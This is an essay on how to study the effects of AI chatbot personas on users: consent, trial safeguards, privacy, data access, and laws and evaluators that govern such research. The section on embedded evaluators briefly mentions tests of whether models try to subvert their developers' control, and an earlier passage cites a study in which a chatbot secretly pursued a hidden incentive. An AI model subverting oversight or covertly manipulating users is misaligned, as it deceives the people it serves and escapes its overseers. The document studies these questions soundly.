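In 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues studied whether people judge experiments more harshly than the policies they compare. According to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, 5,873 participants each judged one decision by a leader, who either imposed one of two policies on everyone or ran an experiment to compare them. In one story, the leader was a hospital director, and the policies were to remind doctors of safety rules with badges or with posters. People often approved of either policy but disapproved of the experiment.

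Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation of why people object to experiments. If 10% of users object to a warm chatbot and a different 10% object to a cool one, either version alone upsets 10%, but a test of both upsets 20%, even if nobody minds experiments themselves. When they compared the experiment with each person's less acceptable policy in seven of the scenarios, the aversion disappeared. But they had to estimate this comparison by pairing ratings from different people.

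In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had the same people judge both policies and the experiment, and many approved of the policies but objected to the experiment. Nina Mazar and colleagues (2023) replicated the original result but mostly failed to find the aversion to experiments in altered scenarios, and concluded that it does not generalize. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that so many details had changed at once that we can learn little from the failures. The aversion therefore seems real in some situations, but we don't know how common it is.

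These surveys can't settle the ethical question, because people may have a right to refuse an experiment even if they dislike experiments for bad reasons. The argument from Meyer and colleagues also depends on people finding both options acceptable, which is doubtful for a warmer persona. Warm versions increased separation distress in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and users who knew this might not want a warm persona.

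Launching without a test could still harm far more people than testing first. Suppose the warmer persona raises everyone's dependence by 0.1 SD. Under the assumptions of the earlier threshold example, launching it to 100 million people would create about 600,000 new cases of problematic dependence. An A/B test that gave it to a million people would create about 6,000. A trial with 2,500 volunteers in the warm group would create about 15 and could detect an effect of that size.

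A company should first test a new version in a trial with people who have agreed to the risk. If that trial rules out an effect as large as 0.1 SD, an A/B test without consent can look for smaller effects, with much less danger to each person. Launching the version untested would be worse than either study, but that doesn't justify starting with the A/B test. And if the company would never have released the version anyway, for example because it was built to be as addictive as possible, the company can't defend an unconsented test by saying that the alternative was to give the version to everyone.

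### What consent costs, and how to reduce the cost

Randomized groups remain comparable when a trial asks for consent, because everyone in both groups has agreed, but the result may not apply to people who refused. Suppose an AI persona raises dependence by 0.5 SD in the loneliest tenth of users and by 0.05 SD in everyone else, an average of 0.095 SD. If 2% of the loneliest tenth volunteer and 4% of everyone else do, the loneliest make up about 5% of the volunteers, and the trial will find an average effect of about 0.074 SD.

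People who know the purpose of a study may change their behaviour. A user who learns that researchers are studying dependence might start counting their visits and cut down. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes how one study of American state legislators dealt with this problem. Some legislators got a letter warning that fact-checkers could expose false statements, others got a letter saying only that researchers were studying politicians' accuracy, and the rest got no letter. The difference between the last two groups measures the effect of being watched. An AI company could similarly compare usage between users who know about a study and users who don't, with both groups using the old persona. It couldn't do this with questionnaires, because they would alert the second group.

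A company can hide the timing of a test without hiding its existence. It could get broad prior consent by asking users to join a panel for a year and explaining that it may change the chatbot's personality and will sometimes ask about their well-being. After a few months, most people will probably stop looking for changes. The invitation has to mention the risk of becoming attached to the chatbot, or people will be agreeing to something much milder than what may happen to them.

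Researchers can also disclose part of the study at the start and the rest in a debriefing. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants consented to the procedures and learned at the end that the chatbot had been pursuing a hidden incentive. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants learned afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. Partial disclosure is better suited to persuasion studies than to trials that may cause dependence, because a debriefing can correct a false belief from a short session but can't undo months of attachment.

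*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) warned participants in advance that some scenarios might include manipulative chatbot behaviour and let them skip any they disliked, though nobody did. A warning like this works well for studying how people judge manipulation, but it would spoil a test of whether manipulation succeeds.

A company that uses a holdout group can announce that it keeps some users on an older version and let anyone switch. It should still analyse people in the groups it first assigned them to. If 5% of the holdout group switch to the new version, a true difference of 0.040 SD will appear as about 0.038 SD, which is a small enough loss to justify letting people switch.

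A company can limit randomization to versions it has good reason to think acceptable, as Dietvorst and colleagues recommend. This reduces the risk, but also the difference between the versions. If the effects of two moderate personas differ by a third as much as those of two extreme ones, the study needs nine times as many people to detect the difference.

### Safeguards in trials that may cause dependence

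Medical researchers sometimes infect healthy volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. Sen and colleagues argue that social scientists who expose people to something potentially harmful can learn from the rules for these challenge trials. Those rules include screening volunteers, using the lowest effective dose, monitoring people during and after the trial, and letting them leave without penalty. Payment should also not be so high that people accept a risk they would otherwise refuse.

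In a trial of a warmer chatbot persona, screening could exclude people with recent suicidal thoughts or psychosis. This protects them, but the trial then can't show that the persona is safe for them, so the company should not release it to everyone on the basis of a good result. It could withhold the persona from these people where it can identify them, and later run a smaller study of them with clinicians involved. To keep participants' exposure as low as the test allows, the trial could use a persona no warmer than the one the company plans to release and limit daily use.

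Monitoring protects participants only if someone responds to the results. Each participant could answer a few questions about mood every week, and a trained person could call within a day if the answers were alarming. Both groups need the same calls, because a kind call may reduce loneliness. The team also needs a rule for when to move a distressed person off the persona, such as when their WHO-5 score is 28 or less, which researchers often use as a sign of likely depression. That person should stay in the analysis and keep receiving surveys, to avoid differential drop-out.

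An independent board that can see which group each person is in should decide whether to stop the whole trial. Suppose the groups are equally large and the persona has no effect. Each psychiatric emergency is then equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance that at least seven of the first eight occur in the warm group is 9/256, or about 3.5%. The board could decide in advance to pause the trial if this happens, because a short pause would do little harm even though the evidence would still be weak.

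The end of the study also needs planning. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants throughout and saw separation distress rise most in the final week, so the consent form should give the end date. After the last main measurement, the company can gradually make the persona less warm over a few weeks and let people save their conversations. The follow-up a month later should also offer help to anyone who is still distressed.

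Children need stronger protection. The US rules for research on children generally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, and they strictly limit studies that carry more than minimal risk without directly benefiting the child. A company's own tests may fall outside these rules. The Facebook paper mentions only one selection criterion, using the site in English, so the experiment may have included teenagers.

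A company that has tested a warmer persona only on adults should not release it to teenagers until it has better evidence. It can still learn about teenagers by testing changes that are likely to reduce risk. For example, with permission from the teenagers and their parents, it could randomly give some teenagers a less flattering assistant or reminders to take a break.

### People who never agreed

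A woman who donates her chats may have written about her sister's abortion or a colleague's drinking. She can consent for herself but not for them, and they probably won't know researchers have the conversations. Removing names helps, but a phrase like "my sister, the only vet in the village" still identifies someone. Letting donors delete conversations before sharing them protects more people, but the deleted conversations are often the ones researchers most need. A better option is to run the classifiers on the donor's computer and send researchers only the labels.

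Labels can also be sensitive, especially if researchers link them to accounts, as Phang and colleagues did. A list of users labeled emotionally dependent by a classifier could harm those users if it leaked, or if a marketing team used it to target subscription offers. Companies can replace account identifiers with random codes, keep the list away from product teams, and delete the key linking codes to accounts when the study ends.

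Summaries of large groups of conversations, like those Clio produces, reveal much less about each person, but repeated summaries can still expose someone. Suppose a company reports every week how many users discussed leaving a violent partner. If the number falls from 50 to 49 in the week that one user deletes their account, and nobody else has joined or left the group, anyone who knows about the deletion can infer what that user had discussed.

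Differential privacy limits what a published count can reveal about any one person by adding random noise, so that any given result is almost equally likely whether or not that person's data is included. If each person appears at most once in a count, the noise commonly has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 people. This hardly matters for a group of 4,000 users, but it would hide a group of 12, such as the first few people harmed by a new version. Researchers looking for rare harms therefore have to accept weaker privacy or detect the harms later.

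## Access to data and who should run the studies

AI companies hold the conversation logs and can randomly assign millions of users to different versions of a chatbot, but they also have the most to lose if a study finds harm. Outsiders can publish evidence of harm more freely, but they usually can't get the data or run the experiments needed to find it. A company can do the research alone or with academics, outsiders can do it without the company's help, or a public body can do it.

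### When a company studies its own product

A company working alone has years of records and can start an A/B test within days. It can also end a study it dislikes without telling anyone that the study existed.

US school districts accuse Meta of burying its own research on the harm its products cause. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes their account of Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen measured the effect of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result. One staff researcher allegedly insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another compared staying silent to tobacco companies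 hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to Fast Company, he blamed "expectation effects", meaning that people who believe Facebook is bad for them expect to feel better without it. This objection is serious, but it justifies running a better study, which was possible. Allcott and colleagues reduced the problem by asking their comparison group to take a short break too, and still found a small benefit. The filing is one side's account in a lawsuit, and Meta's underlying documents were not public at the time, so outsiders could not judge Mercury's method.

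Findings may not reach even the people who run a product. MLex (2026) reports that 29 states suing Meta showed jurors a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting critical teen safety information meant for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published study is honestly reported. Suppose a chatbot makes people 0.10 SD lonelier, and its maker runs ten trials, each with a standard error of 0.05 SD. About five will show a statistically significant harm. If the company publishes only the others, readers will see about five well-run trials with no significant effect, and the published estimates will average about 0.06 SD.

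### When academics work with the company

In the joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI analysed the logs with its own software, the MIT team led the trial with volunteers, and both papers had authors from both institutions. The papers reported that heavy users were lonelier and more dependent, a finding unfavourable to ChatGPT. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the log analysis, because the conversations stayed with the company.

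Much more is known about how Meta worked with academics on its studies of the 2020 US election, which included the deactivation study by Allcott and colleagues. The project's rapporteur, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about who controlled which parts of the project in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

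| Decision or resource | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Research design, interpretation and wording | The academics, but Meta could refuse on privacy or legal grounds |
| Choice of interventions | The academics, but only from changes that Meta allowed, such as deactivation or a feed in order of time |
| Raw data on individual users | Meta's researchers; the academics checked code and watched analyses on a shared screen |
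| Money | Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no payment from it |
| Order of the papers | Both sides, with Meta guiding the choice |
| Publicity | Each side had its own press team |

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project, which he called "independence by permission", was not a model for future collaborations. In his view, research is truly independent only if the company is not its sole source of funding and the researchers have the raw data, can learn from insiders how the platform works, and can guide the order of the work. The project did not meet the conditions on funding and raw data, and it only partly met the other two.

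One incident shows why knowledge of the company matters. The academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the paper, one of the academics expressed regret at not having the data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used some network data. Another team on the project was already working with a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

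The order of the papers probably affected the headlines. Meta's researchers told Wagner that the first four papers were the least likely to find large effects, and they also recommended finishing these first. They had an innocent reason, since experiments are faster to analyse than data that researchers must first link to surveys and voter records. Still, much of the early coverage suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization.

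Meta encouraged that reading. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the papers added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarization. The journal *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed. In Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*, critics called Meta's argument a straw man because serious critics had not claimed that Facebook was the primary source of political discord. The academics got Meta to delay Clegg's statement until the papers were published. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner's account supports the claim that they were independent in interpreting the results, but not in their access to data or the choice of interventions.

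In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that changed what people saw, so the control group in one experiment did not have Facebook's usual algorithm. Companies that run chatbots could cause the same problem by updating a model during a trial. The contract should therefore require the company to record every change and report it to the researchers.

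The partnership was also slow. The academics began designing the studies in spring 2020, and the first papers appeared in July 2023. Only 21 months passed between GPT-4o's launch and its final retirement, so a study of it on that schedule would have appeared after the model was gone.

### When outsiders work without the company

Independent researchers can be much faster. Zhao and colleagues ran their trial of giving up AI and reported the results in the same year. They didn't need any AI company's permission, and no company could ask them to remove a finding.

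This freedom leaves them with smaller and less typical samples. The trial by Zhao and colleagues could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.13 SD. With Meta's help, Allcott and colleagues recruited enough Facebook users to detect effects as small as about 0.045 SD, even without baseline measurements.

Data donation has the same weakness. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and many chatbots have an export button, so a company can't easily prevent donation. But only 237 people donated chats to Zhang and colleagues. If a pattern affects one user in 1,000, there is about a 21% chance that it affects at least one of those donors. Recruiting more donors of the same kind would not remove the selection bias.

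Browser extensions let outside researchers randomize what volunteers see on a website, but the company that runs the site can change it and break the extension. The company may also object, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers used an extension to collect political advertisements. Facebook said it was protecting privacy, while the researchers said it was silencing their work. Lawmakers could create a safe harbour, a rule that prevents companies from suing or banning outside researchers who get volunteers' consent and follow set privacy standards.

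Outsiders also can't see which company A/B test each participant is in. If half the people in an outside trial get a warmer version, the researchers won't know, and they may report the average effect of two products as the effect of one. Random assignment still keeps their groups comparable, but another team that repeats the trial a month later may get a different answer.

### When a public body runs the study

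The UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell a chatbot, has shown that a government can do a lot without deployment data. Its researchers worked on the trial of warm and cold chatbots, the study of people who followed personal advice, and the largest experiment on political persuasion. These studies randomized thousands or tens of thousands of people, more than most universities could afford.

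But the government set it up without legal powers to demand data, so it depends on companies' cooperation for anything that outsiders can't see. For the trial of warmth, its researchers had to alter a model's internal numbers, which they could do with a model that anyone can download but not with ChatGPT as the public uses it. Its experiments therefore show how certain chatbots affect recruited people, and they don't establish how the most popular products affect their users.

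Governments have interests too. A ministry that hopes to attract an AI company's investment may not welcome a finding that the company's product makes people lonely. Government priorities also change. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the new body would concentrate on security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A public body that studies effects on users needs a legal duty to publish, a multi-year budget and a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss.

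### What the law provides

The strongest right of access is in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator reviews each request and passes it to the company, which can ask for changes if the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

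Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025 and list A/B test results as an example of data that researchers can ask for. A request could therefore expose a study like Mercury, if researchers know enough to ask for it. But Article 40 gives access only to data that the company already has, so researchers can't use it to make a company survey its users or run a new experiment.

A standalone chatbot comes under Article 40 only once the Commission designates it. In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, far above the threshold for designation, and the Commission began to assess whether to designate it as a search engine. A designation limited to search might leave out the conversations that matter most, such as those with a lonely user who never searches for anything. Chatbots inside designated platforms, such as Grok on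 X, are easier to cover. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the same Act into how X had managed Grok's risks.

A legal right to data does not guarantee prompt access. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, which could help in a case about diffuse harm. But a regulator would have to show that the harm was significant, and a 0.1 SD rise in dependence might not count as significant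 harm to any one person.

Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes harmful manipulation mainly as large-scale or targeted distortion of beliefs and behaviour. Emotional dependence is not one of the four, though signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Signatories also promise to monitor their models after release and to give some independent evaluators free access for this purpose. Evaluators can use this access to test a model's replies, but not to follow its users.

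California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots. Since January 2026 it has required operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and to send users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they use. The referral counts will be hard to interpret because they can rise when users become more distressed, but also when a chatbot gains users or its detection of distress improves. The counts would be more useful if operators also published the number of active users. The reports do not have to cover dependence or loneliness.

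In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The Commission can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so it could learn of studies that companies never published. However, it cannot legally publish trade secrets, and these inquiries take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

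### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six evaluators publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors.

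None of the assessments these organizations have described measures effects on users. METR's first report from inside Anthropic examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. OpenAI's initial assessments concern "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation into whether models try to subvert their developers' control.

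The closest example is the six-week pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect manipulation, deception and other behaviours. It might find that a test misses a subtle form of flattery, but it would not learn whether users exposed to it became more dependent, because it will read transcripts from training and testing rather than survey users.

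The evaluators can publish, but with restrictions that would matter a great deal in a study of users.

| Evaluator | What the company can withhold | What the evaluator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information in its report on AI research | Disclose that Anthropic redacted something, and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Say if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
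| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how redactions limit its conclusions, and say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something that employees told it |

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

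Nearly everything in a study of users is non-public, including the results of A/B tests, the number of people in each arm and the instructions that make a persona warm. Under similar terms, an evaluator might be allowed to report that a persona "somewhat increased dependence" but not by how much. Readers could not tell a rise of 0.01 SD from one of 0.1 SD. The contract should say in advance that the company cannot redact the outcomes, sample sizes, drop-out, effect estimates or confidence intervals. The company could still withhold how it trained the model.

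Access to staff is limited too. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Wagner's experience at Meta suggests that Von Arx is right to worry, because an evaluator who can only ask precise questions may never learn that relevant research exists, such as a survey of lonely users.

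### Registering company experiments

Lawmakers could require companies to pre-register every test that measures users' well-being or varies a chatbot's personality, and to publish the main results within a year, whatever they are. Medicine has a similar system because unfavourable trials used to go unpublished. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues checked 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator against what had appeared in journals. The regulator considered 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials seemed positive, because most of the unfavourable ones were either unpublished or presented as successes.

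Companies would object that registration reveals their plans to competitors. A registry could keep each plan sealed until the product launches or a year has passed, since the date stamp would still prove that nobody changed the planned outcomes later. Companies would also point out that they run thousands of tests, mostly of things like button colours, but the rule would not apply to those.

A harder objection is that a company that has to publish bad news may stop looking for it, and registration could leave the public knowing less than before. Companies could already draw this lesson from the lawsuit over Project Mercury, since a company that never measures loneliness has no such study for its opponents to find. The remedy is to require measurement as well. For example, the company behind any chatbot with more than 10 million users could be required to survey a random sample of those users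 each year, using the same questionnaire as other companies. Lawmakers could instead protect published studies from use in court, but that would deprive people who had been harmed of evidence they might need.

### Letting outsiders design tests that the platform runs

Outside researchers could propose experiments, and an independent panel would choose which ones the company runs on users who have agreed to take part. The company could reject a proposal for privacy, safety or legal reasons, but would have to publish its reason. The company would randomly assign the users, and a separate survey firm would collect their answers and send them to the researchers and the company at the same time.

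The election project came close to this, but Meta did not let the academics invent new interventions. A company has a fair reason to be cautious, because it is responsible for what its chatbot tells users, and academics can design a harmful persona as easily as a company can. The panel could start with changes likely to reduce risk, such as having the chatbot suggest that the user ask a friend, since many useful tests require nothing more dangerous.

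Outsiders would also have to check that the company ran the test as planned. They could open 400 accounts that the company cannot tell apart from ordinary ones, and compare the replies with the company's list of which accounts were assigned to which version. If the company is splitting users equally and at random, about 180 to 220 of these accounts should get the new version. A number far outside that range, or replies that don't match the list, would reveal a problem.

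### Secure data rooms

In a secure data room, researchers analyse sensitive records on a controlled computer and can take away only results that a reviewer has checked. National statistics offices already let researchers use tax and health records this way. For chat logs, researchers could first write their code using artificial conversations, then run it on the real ones without reading them. People could check the classifiers by reading a small sample of conversations from users who had agreed to it.

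If the company operates the data room, it can watch every query and prepare its response before the researchers have finished. A neutral operator would prevent this, but it would hold a copy of millions of intimate conversations, which could attract hackers. A compromise is to leave the data on the company's computers and have the neutral operator control the accounts, the query records and the release of results.

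Reviewers often refuse to release counts below about ten, to protect individuals. In a study of 100,000 users, a harm that affects one in 20,000 would produce about five cases, and reviewers who apply this threshold would withhold the count. Researchers could report "fewer than ten", or pool several months of data until the count is large enough to release.

### Independent money

The academics in the election project refused Meta's money to protect their credibility, but Wagner pointed out that researchers elsewhere could not afford to. They may not have a university that can pay for research assistants and a press team. Unless researchers had another source of funding, a rule against company money would leave this research to rich institutions.

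A small levy on AI companies could pay for these studies, with a public science funder choosing which ones to run. The trial by Zhao and colleagues offered participants at most about $40,000 in total. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD instead of 0.13 SD would take nearly seven times as many participants and about $270,000 in payments to them. A levy of one cent for each of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT every week in late 2025 would raise $8 million, enough to pay the participants in about 30 trials of that larger size. Salaries would add a lot to the cost.

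Companies might influence a fund they pay for. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has dealt with this risk since 1980 by taking money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two studies that industry had disputed. The reanalysis largely confirmed the link they had found between air pollution and earlier death. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, because a company could not withdraw its money after a bad result.

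### Keeping old models for replication

Once a company retires a model, nobody can repeat experiments on it. If a trial of GPT-4o found a surprising harm, a second team could test only a newer model. If that team got a different result, it would not know whether the first result was a fluke or the product had improved.

Companies could keep each widely used model available to approved researchers for five years. They would need to save its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) as well as its standing instructions, memory system and settings, since any of these can change how warm it seems. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights prevents their permanent loss but doesn't by itself give researchers access.

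Storing a retired model is cheap, but running it ties up expensive chips. Companies could let researchers book it for a few weeks at a time instead of running it all year. If a model was retired because it was unsafe, only screened, consenting adults should use it. Replications should begin soon after a surprising result, because people's expectations change. Someone used to the chatbots of 2030 might find GPT-4o clumsy and not become attached to it, even if many people did in 2025.

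### Dividing the work

Who should run a study depends on the question. Only the company can test a small change to its chatbot's persona quickly enough to decide on a launch, so it should run that test itself, with a registered plan and an outside team free to check the data. Outsiders or a public body are better placed to study whether using chatbots makes people lonelier at all, because every company has an interest in finding that it doesn't. Outsiders can already run such trials with recruited volunteers, and mainly need money to make them larger. Detecting rare harms requires company logs, which a neutral body should be able to check.

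| Arrangement | Depth of data | Power to randomize | Independence | Speed | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Full logs and usage records, but only the surveys it chooses to run | Millions of users, any version | None | Days to months | Complete, including the freedom to publish nothing |
| Company with academics | Deep, but usually through the company's staff | Large, within what the company permits | Partial, and dependent on the contract | Months to years | Good if the contract guarantees it |
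| Outsiders without the company | Surveys, donated chats and browser records from volunteers | Hundreds to thousands of people, and no control over the product itself | High, if the funding is independent | Months | High, though companies may block tools or threaten to sue |
| Public body | Surveys of recruits, and company data if it has legal powers or the company agrees | Tens of thousands of recruits, but company users only with cooperation | High towards companies, lower towards the government | Months for trials, years for legal inquiries | Good if the law requires publication, with limits for trade secrets |
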